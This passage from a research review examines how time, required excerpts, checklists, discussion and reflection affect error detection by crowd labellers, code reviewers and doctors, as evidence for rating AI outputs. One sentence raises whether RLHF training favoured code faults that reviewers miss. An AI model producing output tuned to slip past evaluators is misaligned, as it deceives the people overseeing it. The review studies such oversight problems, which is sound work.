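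Requiring excerpts could improve labels by making workers read more closely. Workers have to find a supporting passage before they can copy it, and those who can't find one may realise that their first impression was wrong. But McDonnell and colleagues suggest that completion times were similar because experienced workers already look for a deciding passage, and that copying it only makes this step explicit. If so, conscientious workers had little to gain, and much of the improvement came from less conscientious ones.

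The excerpt task could explain that by deterring careless workers. In the basic task, a worker can earn five cents by clicking at random. In the excerpt task, finding a plausible passage for a random label takes about as much effort as doing the job honestly, so a careless worker may choose other work. The effect could be large. Suppose half the labels in the basic task came from random clicking, with 50% accuracy, and half from careful workers, with 80% accuracy. The average would be 65%, and removing the random clickers would raise it to 80% even if the careful workers read no more than before.

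The excerpts can also be used to check the labels. The gain from 86% to 92% came from requiring excerpts without using them this way. When McDonnell and colleagues discarded labels whose excerpts didn't resemble any other worker's for the same page, accuracy with five workers rose further, from 92% to 96%.

A human reviewer can also use an excerpt to correct a label. One worker labelled a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to the dog-adoption query but copied a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer saw the contradiction, guessed that the worker had clicked the wrong button and corrected the label. McDonnell and colleagues report that reviewers fixed 82% of first-stage errors and introduced none. Those figures imply a final accuracy of 96%, so they must describe the combined verdict of four reviewers. With a single reviewer, accuracy was 85%.

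The experiment can't separate the effect of closer reading from the effect of deterring workers who click at random. This matters when applying the result to AI outputs, because a company that pays specialists by the hour has few such workers to deter. Testing the excerpt task on workers already known to be careful would show how much of the effect remains without deterrence.

The method is also harder to apply to error detection, because raters can usually quote a passage that shows why a page is relevant, but no passage in a correct answer shows that it is free of errors. If raters had to quote evidence only when they rejected an output, approving would be easier than rejecting, and the false approval rate could rise. Requiring evidence for approvals too, such as the source passage that confirms each main claim, would avoid this but take longer.

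### Marking passages in chatbot answers

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* applied a similar idea to long chatbot answers. Raters highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and then chose the better of two answers. The full procedure averaged 455 seconds per pair, 9% more than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. Both averages exclude unusually long times to reduce the influence of breaks. The difference is probably small because a rater who has worked through a hard question and two long answers has already noticed most of what there is to mark.

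The study measured time and training value. It had no gold labels for the comparisons, so it can't show whether raters who marked passages chose the better answer more often. The raters agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all on exactly which passages to mark. The low agreement on passages suggests that a passage one rater left unmarked shouldn't count as approved. It may not reflect carelessness, since nobody had asked the raters to mark every fault.

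To measure how useful the labels were for training, the researchers had a language model rewrite each disliked passage, then trained the model to prefer the new version to the old. They used human judgments to rate the resulting models on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into a score, as in chess. The model trained on step-by-step rewrites scored 1634, and the model trained on plain choices scored 1465. That gap corresponds to winning about 73% of contests, but it is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points. Much of the benefit probably comes from the extra information in each label, since developers can see from a highlighted passage what to change.

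### Arguing with another rater

Raters can also use written reasons to start a discussion. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired crowdworkers who had given different answers and let them argue in a chat window, much as doctors do when they adjudicate a disputed diagnosis. The main experiment used 23 hard questions about whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a particular place. Under the rules, a reader may conclude that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city. Workers first received training and had to pass a strict test.

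Chen and colleagues compared these discussions with an older method, in which a worker reads one counter-argument that someone else wrote earlier and can then change their answer. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points with discussion and by 6.8 with the single counter-argument, a statistically significant difference.

Discussion took far more time and cost more money than counter-arguments. Each discussion used an average of 225 seconds of worker time, including some waiting for the partner to reply, while reading a counter-argument and reconsidering took under 14 seconds. Workers had about one discussion per question but saw counter-arguments on only about three-quarters of the questions. Per question, counter-arguments added 6.8 points for roughly 10 seconds of work, and discussion added 16.7 points for roughly 225 seconds. Each participant earned 50 cents for a discussion and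 5 cents for reconsidering, on top of up to 10 cents for the original answer and reason. A buyer of labels would do well to try counter-arguments first and keep discussion for questions on which workers still disagree.

In a second test, 12 workers tried seven puzzles that involved finding the one word that fitted some clues and avoided others. Accuracy rose from 66.7% before discussion to 98.8% after it (consistent with 56 and then 83 right answers out of 84). Discussions averaged 124 seconds. There was no comparison group, and workers earned bonuses for right answers, including one for holding the right answer when a discussion ended. Each worker also had about six discussions, so a good argument could pass from one pair to the next.

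The puzzles suited discussion unusually well. Chen and colleagues built each one to have a single best answer that experts agreed on, and a worker who missed it could recognise it once a partner explained the link. Discussion then lets partners search for the answer together. It can also correct some knowledge-limited errors, because a partner may know something that the rater doesn't. From the transcripts of the main test, Chen and colleagues attributed 18% of the changed answers to a worker learning the rules and 79% to a convincing argument.

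Unlike the freelance writers in the reading experiments, the workers in *Cicero* argued for answers they believed, and in the main test their pay didn't depend on who won. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the large gains in *Cicero* are evidence about discussion between partners who are honest but sometimes wrong. The gains may not hold when one partner benefits from misleading the other.

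### When explaining makes judgment worse

Giving reasons can also make people's judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the rankings of trained tasters. Among students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, the average correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argue that people asked for reasons focus on those that are plausible and easy to put into words, such as a jam's lumpiness, and then change their opinions to match.

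In a relevance judgment, the reasons that are easiest to put into words are often the evidence itself, because a rater can copy out a sentence from, say, a web page about adopting dogs. A jam taster has no such sentence to quote, so it isn't surprising that giving reasons helped in the relevance experiment and hurt in the jam experiment. Ratings of chatbot answers include both kinds of judgment. A rater asked to explain an overall preference could easily focus on headings, length or a friendly tone, and give them more weight than before. Asking the rater to quote the wrong claim and the source that contradicts it makes this less likely.

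Who will read the reason also matters. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to somebody else. Accountability encouraged careful, self-critical thought mainly when people learned of it before forming an opinion, didn't know the audience's view, and believed the audience was well informed, valued accuracy, and cared how they had reached their judgment. People who knew the audience's view tended to shift towards it, and those who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had said.

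McDonnell's excerpt task meets several of these conditions, because workers knew from the instructions that they would need a supporting passage and had no obvious way to tell which label the researchers wanted. A labelling company could easily break these conditions by asking for a reason after the rater has chosen, which encourages the rater to defend the choice. It could also break them by paying raters for agreeing with the majority, which gives them a motive to guess what others will say, and that guess will be the wrong label when most people miss a subtle error.

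Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability does little for knowledge-limited errors such as neglecting sample size, which people need special training to avoid.

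## Code review: reading speed and checklists

Programmers at most software companies read each other's changes before adding them to a shared program. A reviewer reads the new and altered lines, comments on any problems, and approves the change or asks for corrections. Approving a faulty change is much like approving a wrong chatbot answer, but code is easier to study because experimenters can plant a fault at a known line and check whether a comment identifies it. A reviewer who comments at random will rarely identify the fault, so lucky guesses matter much less than in a choice between two answers.

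Reviewers have to understand a change before they can judge it. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), an observational study of expert reviewers, describes how they build that understanding opportunistically instead of following a fixed procedure. Reviewers spend only part of a review looking for faults. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only about 15% of the changes that followed a review concerned how the program worked. Most of the others improved its structure or documentation.

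### Lines per hour

Ten minutes is plenty of time to review a 20-line change but far too little for 2,000 lines, so researchers usually measure a reviewer's time as a reading speed, in lines per hour. They often measure success as the number of defects found per line. Together, these measures trace the detection curve, P(t), which is the probability of finding any one defect when the reviewer spends time t on each line. If the code has D defects per line, the reviewer finds D × P(t) defects per line. The time per line is the inverse of the reading speed, so t is 18 seconds at 200 lines an hour and 6 seconds at 600. If D is similar from one change to the next, a drop in defects found per line at higher speeds means that reviewers are missing more defects.

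Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied reading speed in records from the Personal Software Process, in which developers log their time and defects and review their own designs and code before testing. The records covered 371 programs in one dataset and 246 in another. Reading speed had a significant effect on the share of defects that reviews removed. When developers read at or below the recommended maximum of 200 lines an hour, they found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

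Good developers might both read slowly and find more defects, so Kemerer and Paulk controlled for developer ability and other features of the process. They used some mixed models, which can account for several programs coming from the same person. Reading speed still mattered, so differences in ability probably don't explain the whole effect. But these controls can't remove every difference between reviews. A developer who is tired one evening might read quickly and miss defects that they would also have missed at a slower pace.

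The "more than half" figure probably overstates how well reviewers would find subtle errors. Syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, are the most common type of coding defect in PSP records, and a compiler would catch most of them anyway. The total also leaves out defects that nobody ever discovered. Finally, the developers were reviewing their own code, so they knew what each line was meant to do, which helps with catching slips but not with catching their own misunderstandings.

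Industry advice allows a faster pace. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reading fewer than 500 lines an hour, with 200 lines as a good limit for one review and 400 as the absolute maximum. The programming blog mikeconley.ca, quoting what appears to be the same study, reports that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were above average at finding defects, while those who read more than 450 found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Both sets of advice favour slower reading, but their recommended maximums of 200 and 500 are too far apart to show where the benefit levels off.

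### Why the speed data can mislead

None of these figures come from an experiment that assigned reading speeds at random, and they could overstate the benefit of time for several reasons. One is that reading speed and defects found per line are both calculated from the number of lines. Suppose a change contains 100 lines of difficult logic and 400 lines of routine definitions. The reviewer skims the definitions, which raises the reading speed, and the definitions contain few defects, which lowers the number found per line. The data would show fast reading alongside poor detection even if the reviewer had missed nothing.

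Finding more defects can also make a review slower, because writing comments takes time. A reviewer who finds eight defects has eight explanations to write and will appear to have read more slowly than a reviewer who finds none.

On the other hand, reviewers slow down for confusing code, as other raters do for hard items, and this could hide a real benefit from the extra time. The overall direction of the bias isn't clear, though routine code and time spent on comments seem likely to matter a lot in industrial data.

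### A 600-line change at two speeds

Suppose a 600-line change contains 12 defects. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour takes three hours and, if Kemerer and Paulk's figure applies here, finds at least six of them. A reviewer who reads 600 lines an hour takes one hour. The simple detection curve estimates how many defects the faster reviewer finds, but this estimate depends on the ceiling k, the share of defects that the reviewer could find with unlimited time. The table assumes that the slower reviewer finds exactly six.

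| Ceiling (k) | Found in one hour | Found in three hours | Gain from two more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 51% | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

If the ceiling, meaning the share of defects a reviewer can recognise, is 100%, the slow reviewer would find more in a fourth hour. If it is 51%, the slow reviewer has already found nearly all the defects they can recognise, and even the fast reviewer has found about three-quarters of them. A single measurement at 200 lines an hour fits both cases, so a company can't use it to decide whether to pay for more time or for more knowledgeable reviewers.

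The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is as alert in the third hour as in the first. According to mikeconley.ca's account of the industrial study, reviewers find defects at a steady rate for about an hour, and then the rate drops. A company would probably do better to split the change into three parts, or at least to review it in three sittings.

Instead of giving one reviewer three hours, a team could ask three people to read the whole change for an hour each. On the simple curve, three reviewers who can recognise the same defects find six between them, as one reviewer would in three hours. But if each can recognise a different, random 60% of the defects, they find about 7.3, because the group can recognise defects that one reviewer would miss even with more time.

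Raters who judge code from chatbots may have to read much faster than any of these reviewers. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer reads about 17 lines in five minutes. A rater who has five minutes to judge a 100-line program must read at 1,200 lines an hour, or faster if they also run it.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Reviewers who are given a checklist are often also told to look for a particular type of problem. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, separated the two. They asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The code had two security flaws. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

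Braz and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues. The third also received a checklist of 22 security questions, including one related to each flaw, and the fourth received a shorter list of seven questions, all relevant to the change.

| Group | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
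|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Told to look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Told, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Told, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction tripled the probability that a reviewer found at least one flaw, and the checklists added little or nothing to that. Eight of the 33 uninstructed reviewers (24%) found at least one, compared with 84 of the 117 instructed reviewers (72%). Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but this is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

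Extra suspicion alone can't account for this, because reviewers had to identify the flaw and not merely reject the change. The instruction did tell them what type of error to look for, though. A company can do the same if it knows what kind of error to expect, but a rater looking for an unknown error in a chatbot answer has no such hint. The experiment also can't show whether the instruction made reviewers more likely to miss ordinary bugs, because Braz and colleagues had tried to remove every problem except the two security flaws.

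The result for checklists is less certain than the nearly identical percentages suggest. For the logged password, the difference between reviewers with and without a checklist has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. More than two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment left before the end, which could have removed reviewers with little patience for a checklist.

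Reviewers gave different reasons for missing the two flaws. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the logged password mostly said they had focused on other matters or overlooked the line, while the most common explanation for missing MD5 was a lack of knowledge. After adjustment for experience and other factors, longer reviews were associated with a better chance of finding the logged password. The association with finding MD5 was weaker and not statistically significant. This pattern would be expected if finding the password depended mostly on searching the code thoroughly, and finding MD5 more often depended on knowledge. However, reviewers chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not have caused the better detection, and the difference between the two associations could be due to chance.

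The participants' comments show the uses and limits of the checklists. One participant hadn't seen what the program wrote to the log until a checklist item prompted them to look again. The checklist led another to search the web for how strong MD5 was, a gap in knowledge that a few more minutes could fix. But a third had noticed MD5 and thought it was a good choice, and asking whether the algorithm is secure doesn't help a reviewer who is confident in the wrong answer.

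### Checklists for longer and harder changes

Hatton (2008) analysed 308 inspections by industrial engineers over three years and, as in the laboratory, found no clear evidence that checklists significantly improved them. Individual engineers found 53% of the faults on average, but some found faults ten times as fast as others. Differences this large would make a small benefit from a checklist hard to detect. They also suggest that choosing the right reviewer could matter more than improving the checklist.

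Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested a more demanding form of guidance. They hired professional Java developers from an outsourcing company in India and randomly assigned them to review code with no aid, with an 18-item checklist or with a guided checklist. The guided checklist had the same items, but the software took reviewers through the change one class and method at a time, highlighted the relevant code and required them to mark each item before moving on.

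The 67 developers in the final sample, most with little experience of code review, each reviewed three changes to a text editor. The speeds below are the number of lines displayed divided by the average review time across all groups.

| Change | Lines shown | Defects | Lines per hour | Found with no aid | Found with checklist | Found with guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | about 115 | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
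| Large A | 490 | 9 | about 1,500 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large B | 233 | 10 | about 710 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |

Across all three changes, developers found 7.0% of defects with no aid, 9.7% with the checklist and 7.3% with the guided checklist. Reviewing all three took an average of 51 minutes with no aid, 52 with the checklist and 82 with the guided checklist. A few very slow reviewers inflated the guided group's average, but its median was also higher than the unaided group's, at 53 minutes compared with 42. The guided group therefore spent more time without finding noticeably more defects overall.

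Some comparisons within individual changes did favour guidance. In regression models, the guided checklist was associated with more defects found in the small change, and the ordinary checklist with more defects found per minute in Large B. But Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues compared several outcomes across three changes, and only 15 people used the guided version, so one or two favourable results could easily be due to chance.

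Reading speed wasn't the main obstacle. On the small change, developers read more slowly than the PSP maximum of 200 lines an hour and still found only an eighth of the defects. They read Large A about twice as fast as Large B but found a larger share of its defects, probably because the defects in B were harder. Many developers may not have understood the code. On average, they answered 1.45 of 4 comprehension questions correctly for Large A and 1.37 of 3 for Large B. Developers who spent longer understood more, but they chose their own pace, so the extra time may not have been the cause.

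A checklist could still help by making sure reviewers cover the whole change. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review*, a 2024 survey of the research, reports that reviewers give disproportionate attention to the files that appear first. A checklist that sends them to every file would counteract this. The survey also concludes that checklists tend to help with complex reviews and may hurt performance on simple ones, perhaps because reviewers who could keep the whole change in mind spend time on irrelevant questions instead. The small change above doesn't fit this pattern, but it is weak evidence against it because it had only three defects.

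Reviewers can find some defects only by combining information from separate parts of a program. Suppose one function returns a temperature in Celsius and another function, 300 lines away, treats it as Fahrenheit. Each looks correct by itself. With a checklist item such as "check the units", the reviewer knows what to look for but still has to trace the value through the program and remember what happened to it. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) covers research that links success with such scattered defects to working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once. Larger and more complex changes also led to worse reviews. Reading each line more slowly won't necessarily reveal this type of error, and a checklist that splits the program into small pieces might even hide it.

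### Code written by AI

Reviewers seem to look longer at code when they believe an AI wrote it. Khojah and colleagues used an eye tracker to follow 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files with an average of 77 lines. Human programmers had written all the code, but the researchers labelled selected passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without. Reviewers had up to 10 minutes per file.

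Participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60% longer, with the largest increase for more complex code. Their eye movements between fixation points were about as long as before, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that they read no more thoroughly. The label may not explain all of the extra time, because the software also highlighted the labelled passages and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. In interviews, 14 participants said they had used the prompt in their review, as a requirement to check the code against or as background.

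The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but deliberately didn't score whether participants found them. The experiment therefore shows that a label can change how long people look at code, but not that it helps them find faults. A reviewer who spends longer on a line because it seems suspicious may learn no more about it than one who reads it at a normal pace.

Smaller increases also appear in everyday work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a tool that drafts a code fix in response to a reviewer's comment. Reviewers who were shown these fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at a change, evidently because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's. The researchers saw the extra time as a problem and collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen, after which the increase disappeared.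 This saves reviewers' time but leaves more of the checking to the change's author. Whether it was a good idea depends partly on whether the extra time had helped reviewers catch faults.

Spending longer on a change may not help reviewers if the evidence of a problem is elsewhere in the program. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that AI agents often wrote new code where they could have reused existing code, which made their changes more redundant than those of human developers. Yet reviewers responded to the AI's changes in a more neutral or positive tone. Huang suggests that the code looked plausible enough to hide the redundancy. This explanation is reasonable, because a duplicate function can look fine to someone who doesn't know that the original exists, although a reviewer's tone doesn't prove that they missed anything. Searching the rest of the program would expose the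 duplicate more reliably than rereading the change. Huang's comparison doesn't establish whether training favoured faults that reviewers miss, which other researchers have tested with programming answers from models trained with RLHF.

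## Doctors told to slow down, to use checklists or to discuss a case

Code reviewers usually set their own reading speed, so we can't tell from their records what would happen if somebody told them to slow down. Medical researchers have given doctors that instruction. Diagnosis is harder than approving or rejecting an answer, because the doctor has to name the disease, but doctors make similar errors. They overlook a finding in the notes that doesn't fit the diagnosis, or don't know what it means.

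The instruction to slow down comes from dual-process theory, which divides reasoning into two systems. System 1 is fast, automatic and mostly unconscious, and relies on shortcuts such as matching a new case to remembered ones. System 2 is slow, deliberate and limited by working memory. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) describes a common view in medicine that errors come from System 1's shortcuts, and that doctors can prevent these errors by taking more time to reason analytically. One such shortcut leads to availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes to mind easily, perhaps because the doctor made it recently.

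But fast judgments can be surprisingly good. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy after a fifth of a second. Both sides of the debate accept that fast reasoning sometimes fails, but they disagree about whether slowing down corrects the failures.

### Sixty-nine seconds or eighty-nine

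Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, tested the instruction to slow down on second-year residents (doctors in postgraduate training) who had just taken part of Canada's licensing exam. Each resident diagnosed 20 internal medicine cases on a computer. In 2010, the researchers told 96 residents to be as quick as they could without making mistakes. In 2011, they told 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective.

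The careful group averaged 89 seconds per case and the quick group 69. The careful group got 45.0% of diagnoses right and the quick group 44.5%, which isn't a significant difference.

The two groups came from different years and weren't randomly assigned, so one may have been stronger than the other. The study could also have missed a modest benefit from the instruction, because with groups of this size the margin of error is about 0.27 standard deviations of the residents' scores. If that standard deviation was 15 percentage points, the margin would be about four points.

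Twenty seconds isn't much extra time, either, and a resident who didn't recognise the disease could do little except look at the same findings again. Accuracy was moderately correlated with licensing exam scores, as one would expect if many of the errors came from a lack of knowledge. Norman and colleagues conclude that simply encouraging doctors to slow down isn't enough to improve accuracy. That seems right for a short delay on a case with nothing more to look up, but the experiment doesn't show that extra time is useless in general.

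### Why correct diagnoses come sooner

In both of Norman's groups, wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than correct ones. Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) had already studied this pattern in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*. Their participants took the 2010 exam, so the sample probably overlaps with Norman's quick group. They found that rapid diagnoses were more accurate, even after controlling for what the doctors knew. These results don't establish that thinking longer makes doctors worse.

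Skilled doctors are often both faster and more accurate, which is one problem with that conclusion. In *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns*, gastroenterologists got 77% of cases right in an average of 5.5 seconds, while second-year medical students got 62% right in 8.2 seconds. Controlling for exam scores removes only part of this difference, because exams don't measure everything that makes a doctor good at diagnosis.

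Staal and colleagues controlled for skill by comparing each doctor's correct diagnoses with the same doctor's errors. Their 117 residents took an average of 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 seconds over wrong ones, so the pattern isn't just due to better doctors being quicker. But this comparison doesn't control for case difficulty. Staal and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the whole pattern, partly because residents judged their own performance poorly. Residents with higher average confidence were hardly more accurate than the rest. Individual residents may still have been able to tell hard cases from easy ones, though. They were about 12 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, in the diagnoses they got right, and rated those cases about 9 points less complex. Difficulty therefore remains a likely explanation.

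Even if every case were equally hard, correct diagnoses would tend to come sooner, because a doctor who finds the answer stops looking. If a doctor's search follows the simple detection curve with a ceiling of 100% and a time constant of one minute, the doctor finds 63% of diagnoses in the first minute and 86% by the end of the second. If the doctor then gives up, the correct diagnoses take an average of 41 seconds and the failures all take 120. Slow thinking would look harmful in the log, although the second minute raised accuracy by 23 percentage points.

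Some studies find the opposite correlation. In *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, medical students worked through 12,400 simulated cases. They spent an average of 9.0 minutes on the patient's history when they got the diagnosis right and 6.2 minutes when they got it wrong. Spending longer could give these students new information, because they had to explore the case and order tests. But diligent students may also have known more, so neither this correlation nor Sherbino's settles the effect of added time.

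Stronger evidence comes from *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*. Participants answered clinical questions with three possible answers, first unaided and then with a tool for searching the medical literature. They were under time pressure only in the second stage.

| Time pressure during the search | Correct before searching | Correct after searching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
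| High | 31% | 41% | 10 points |
| Medium | 35% | 55% | 20 points |
| Low | 36% | 65% | 29 points |

The groups all started close to chance, and those with more time gained much more from the search. Unlike Norman's residents, they could use the time to look up facts.

### A second look in fixed steps

Doctors who reconsider a diagnosis can correct it, but they can also abandon one that was right. *Blink or think* analysed the keystrokes of 500 residents taking a certification exam in internal medicine. The residents changed their answers to 12% of diagnosis questions, or 9.6 out of 80. Changes from wrong to right were almost twice as likely as changes from right to wrong, which suggests a net gain of about three questions at most. The residents chose which questions to reconsider, so requiring them to reconsider every question might have helped less.

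In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues tested whether a structured second look could correct errors caused by availability bias. They recruited 18 first-year and 18 second-year internal medicine residents in Rotterdam. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled the earlier cases but had different diagnoses. Finally, they reanalysed the findings in those four cases in a structured way. The table gives their average scores out of 4.

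| | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Other cases, quick diagnosis | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Lookalike cases, quick diagnosis | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| Lookalike cases, after reflection | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on the lookalikes and gave the earlier, now wrong, diagnosis twice as often as on cases without that preparation. Reflection recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. The first-year residents showed no such bias and did better on the lookalikes, perhaps because they had fewer patterns in memory to mislead them. Reflection improved their scores too, so some of its benefit probably didn't come from correcting availability bias.

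The experiment had no group that took a second look without the structured steps, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the steps and how much from extra time after a deliberately hasty start. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* described an editorial by two physicians, Stephen Pauker and John Wong, who objected that Mamede and colleagues hadn't considered how much time reflection takes. Pauker and Wong thought doctors would have to use reflection selectively.

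### Why the steps might matter

*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the procedure that Mamede and colleagues developed. The doctor reads the case and writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that would be expected if it were correct but are absent. The doctor then thinks of alternative diagnoses and repeats these steps for each.

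Suppose a doctor who saw a patient with viral hepatitis last week now sees another patient with jaundice and immediately thinks of hepatitis. If told to be careful, the doctor may reread the notes with hepatitis in mind and see that the jaundice, tiredness and nausea all fit. Under the procedure, the doctor also looks for signs of hepatitis that should be present but aren't. Acute hepatitis usually causes very high levels of liver enzymes in the blood, and this patient's are only slightly raised. The doctor must then name alternatives, and a blocked bile duct is an obvious one.

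This doctor knew everything needed to avoid the error but stopped searching too soon. The procedure makes the doctor search again, focusing on the evidence that doctors are most likely to neglect once they favour a diagnosis. It wouldn't help a doctor who didn't know how hepatitis affects liver enzymes.

Doctors who are simply told to take more care must work out for themselves which cases need more thought, and they may get little warning. In an exploratory analysis by Staal and colleagues, residents who wrongly repeated an earlier diagnosis took an average of 115 seconds, the same as for correct diagnoses. Other errors took 136 seconds. Only 28 residents made the first type of error, and the difference in time between the two types of error wasn't statistically significant. If the difference is real, doctors who are biased by an earlier diagnosis decide as quickly as when they are correct,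 so they don't hesitate in a way that could alert them to the error.

Knowing how a bias works also helps researchers design steps against it. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* tested students on cases with a conspicuous finding that pointed to the wrong disease. Students correctly diagnosed 27% of cases without such a finding, 17% when it came at the end of the description and 11% when it came at the beginning. The difference between end and beginning wasn't statistically significant. A procedure aimed at this bias could ask students to set the most striking finding aside and explain the others first, but the experiment didn't test this.

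Even known biases don't appear in every experiment. Staal and colleagues used the method from Mamede's experiment with more than three times as many residents and found no significant availability bias. They suggest that their cases may have had so many possible diagnoses that the residents reasoned analytically from the start. The review *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes a study of dengue fever in which availability bias did cause errors, but reflection didn't always correct them.

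### Checklists and missing knowledge

Some checklists are general reminders to watch for bias, while others list diseases that could explain a symptom. Staal and colleagues report that general debiasing checklists didn't improve accuracy, and neither did training doctors to interrupt their own fast reasoning. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a tool called SLOW in a randomised trial with cases designed to induce bias, and it didn't improve accuracy either. A prescribed routine therefore isn't enough by itself, but it may help more if doctors use it to re-examine the findings of the case rather than their own thinking.

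A list of possible diseases can remind doctors of a diagnosis they know but haven't considered. Such oversights are a frequent cause of missed diagnoses, according to *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a randomised experiment which found that the benefit of these lists varied from case to case. Some variation is to be expected, since a reminder is useful only when the right disease is on the list and the doctor hasn't already thought of it.

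In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman (2024) argues that errors come from a lack of access to the relevant knowledge rather than from the wrong mode of thinking, and that fast and slow reasoning both produce them. If he is right, teaching doctors about diseases should protect them from errors better than teaching them about biases.

*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020) tested that prediction with 91 residents in Brazil. Residents first practised distinguishing diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea, with feedback. A week later, the researchers tried to bias them towards a particular diagnosis, as in the Rotterdam experiment. Staal and colleagues cite the study as evidence that knowledge reduces bias. If that's right, the ceiling matters even for errors that look like lapses of attention, since a doctor who knows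 exactly how two diseases differ is less likely to mistake one for the other at first sight. (Raters of AI answers face a similar ceiling when they judge subjects they don't know.)

### The average benefit

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 students and medical professionals. The experiments tested tools meant to improve reasoning at work, including reflection procedures and checklists. The paper reports the size of the benefit as Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores with and without a tool, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

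The results varied considerably between experiments. Without the three that had trained participants with the tool beforehand, g was 0.20 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is a gain of about 3 points (1.5 to 4.4). An average participant with a tool would score higher than about 58% of those without one.

A benefit this small is within the margin of error of Norman's experiment, so its null result doesn't show that a general call for care works less well than the average tool. The meta-analysis also found no factor that distinguished the more effective tools. The case for aiming a procedure at a known bias therefore rests mainly on the reasoning above and on comparisons between separate experiments. A direct test would give doctors the same extra time and randomly assign them either to follow fixed steps or to use the time as they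 liked.

An earlier meta-analysis by Prakash and colleagues, *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, found a larger effect of 0.38 (interval 0.23 to 0.52) for guided reflection alone. However, its evidence was weak. Monash Health (2020), an Australian health service, noted that the results were considered "clear and likely to be true" in only five of the full review's 44 studies.

In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) compared first impressions with a short and a long version of guided reflection among 186 fourth- and fifth-year students. Neither version improved accuracy. The students may have known too little to use the steps, though the first-year residents in Rotterdam did improve.

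Accuracy scores also don't measure the harm that unnecessary doubt can cause. Staal and colleagues warn that making doctors reconsider correct diagnoses could lead them to order more tests and diagnose disease too readily.

### When three specialists discuss an image

Doctors can also pool their judgments and discuss the cases they disagree on. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, did this with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels. Doctors grade this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. An early sign is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot.

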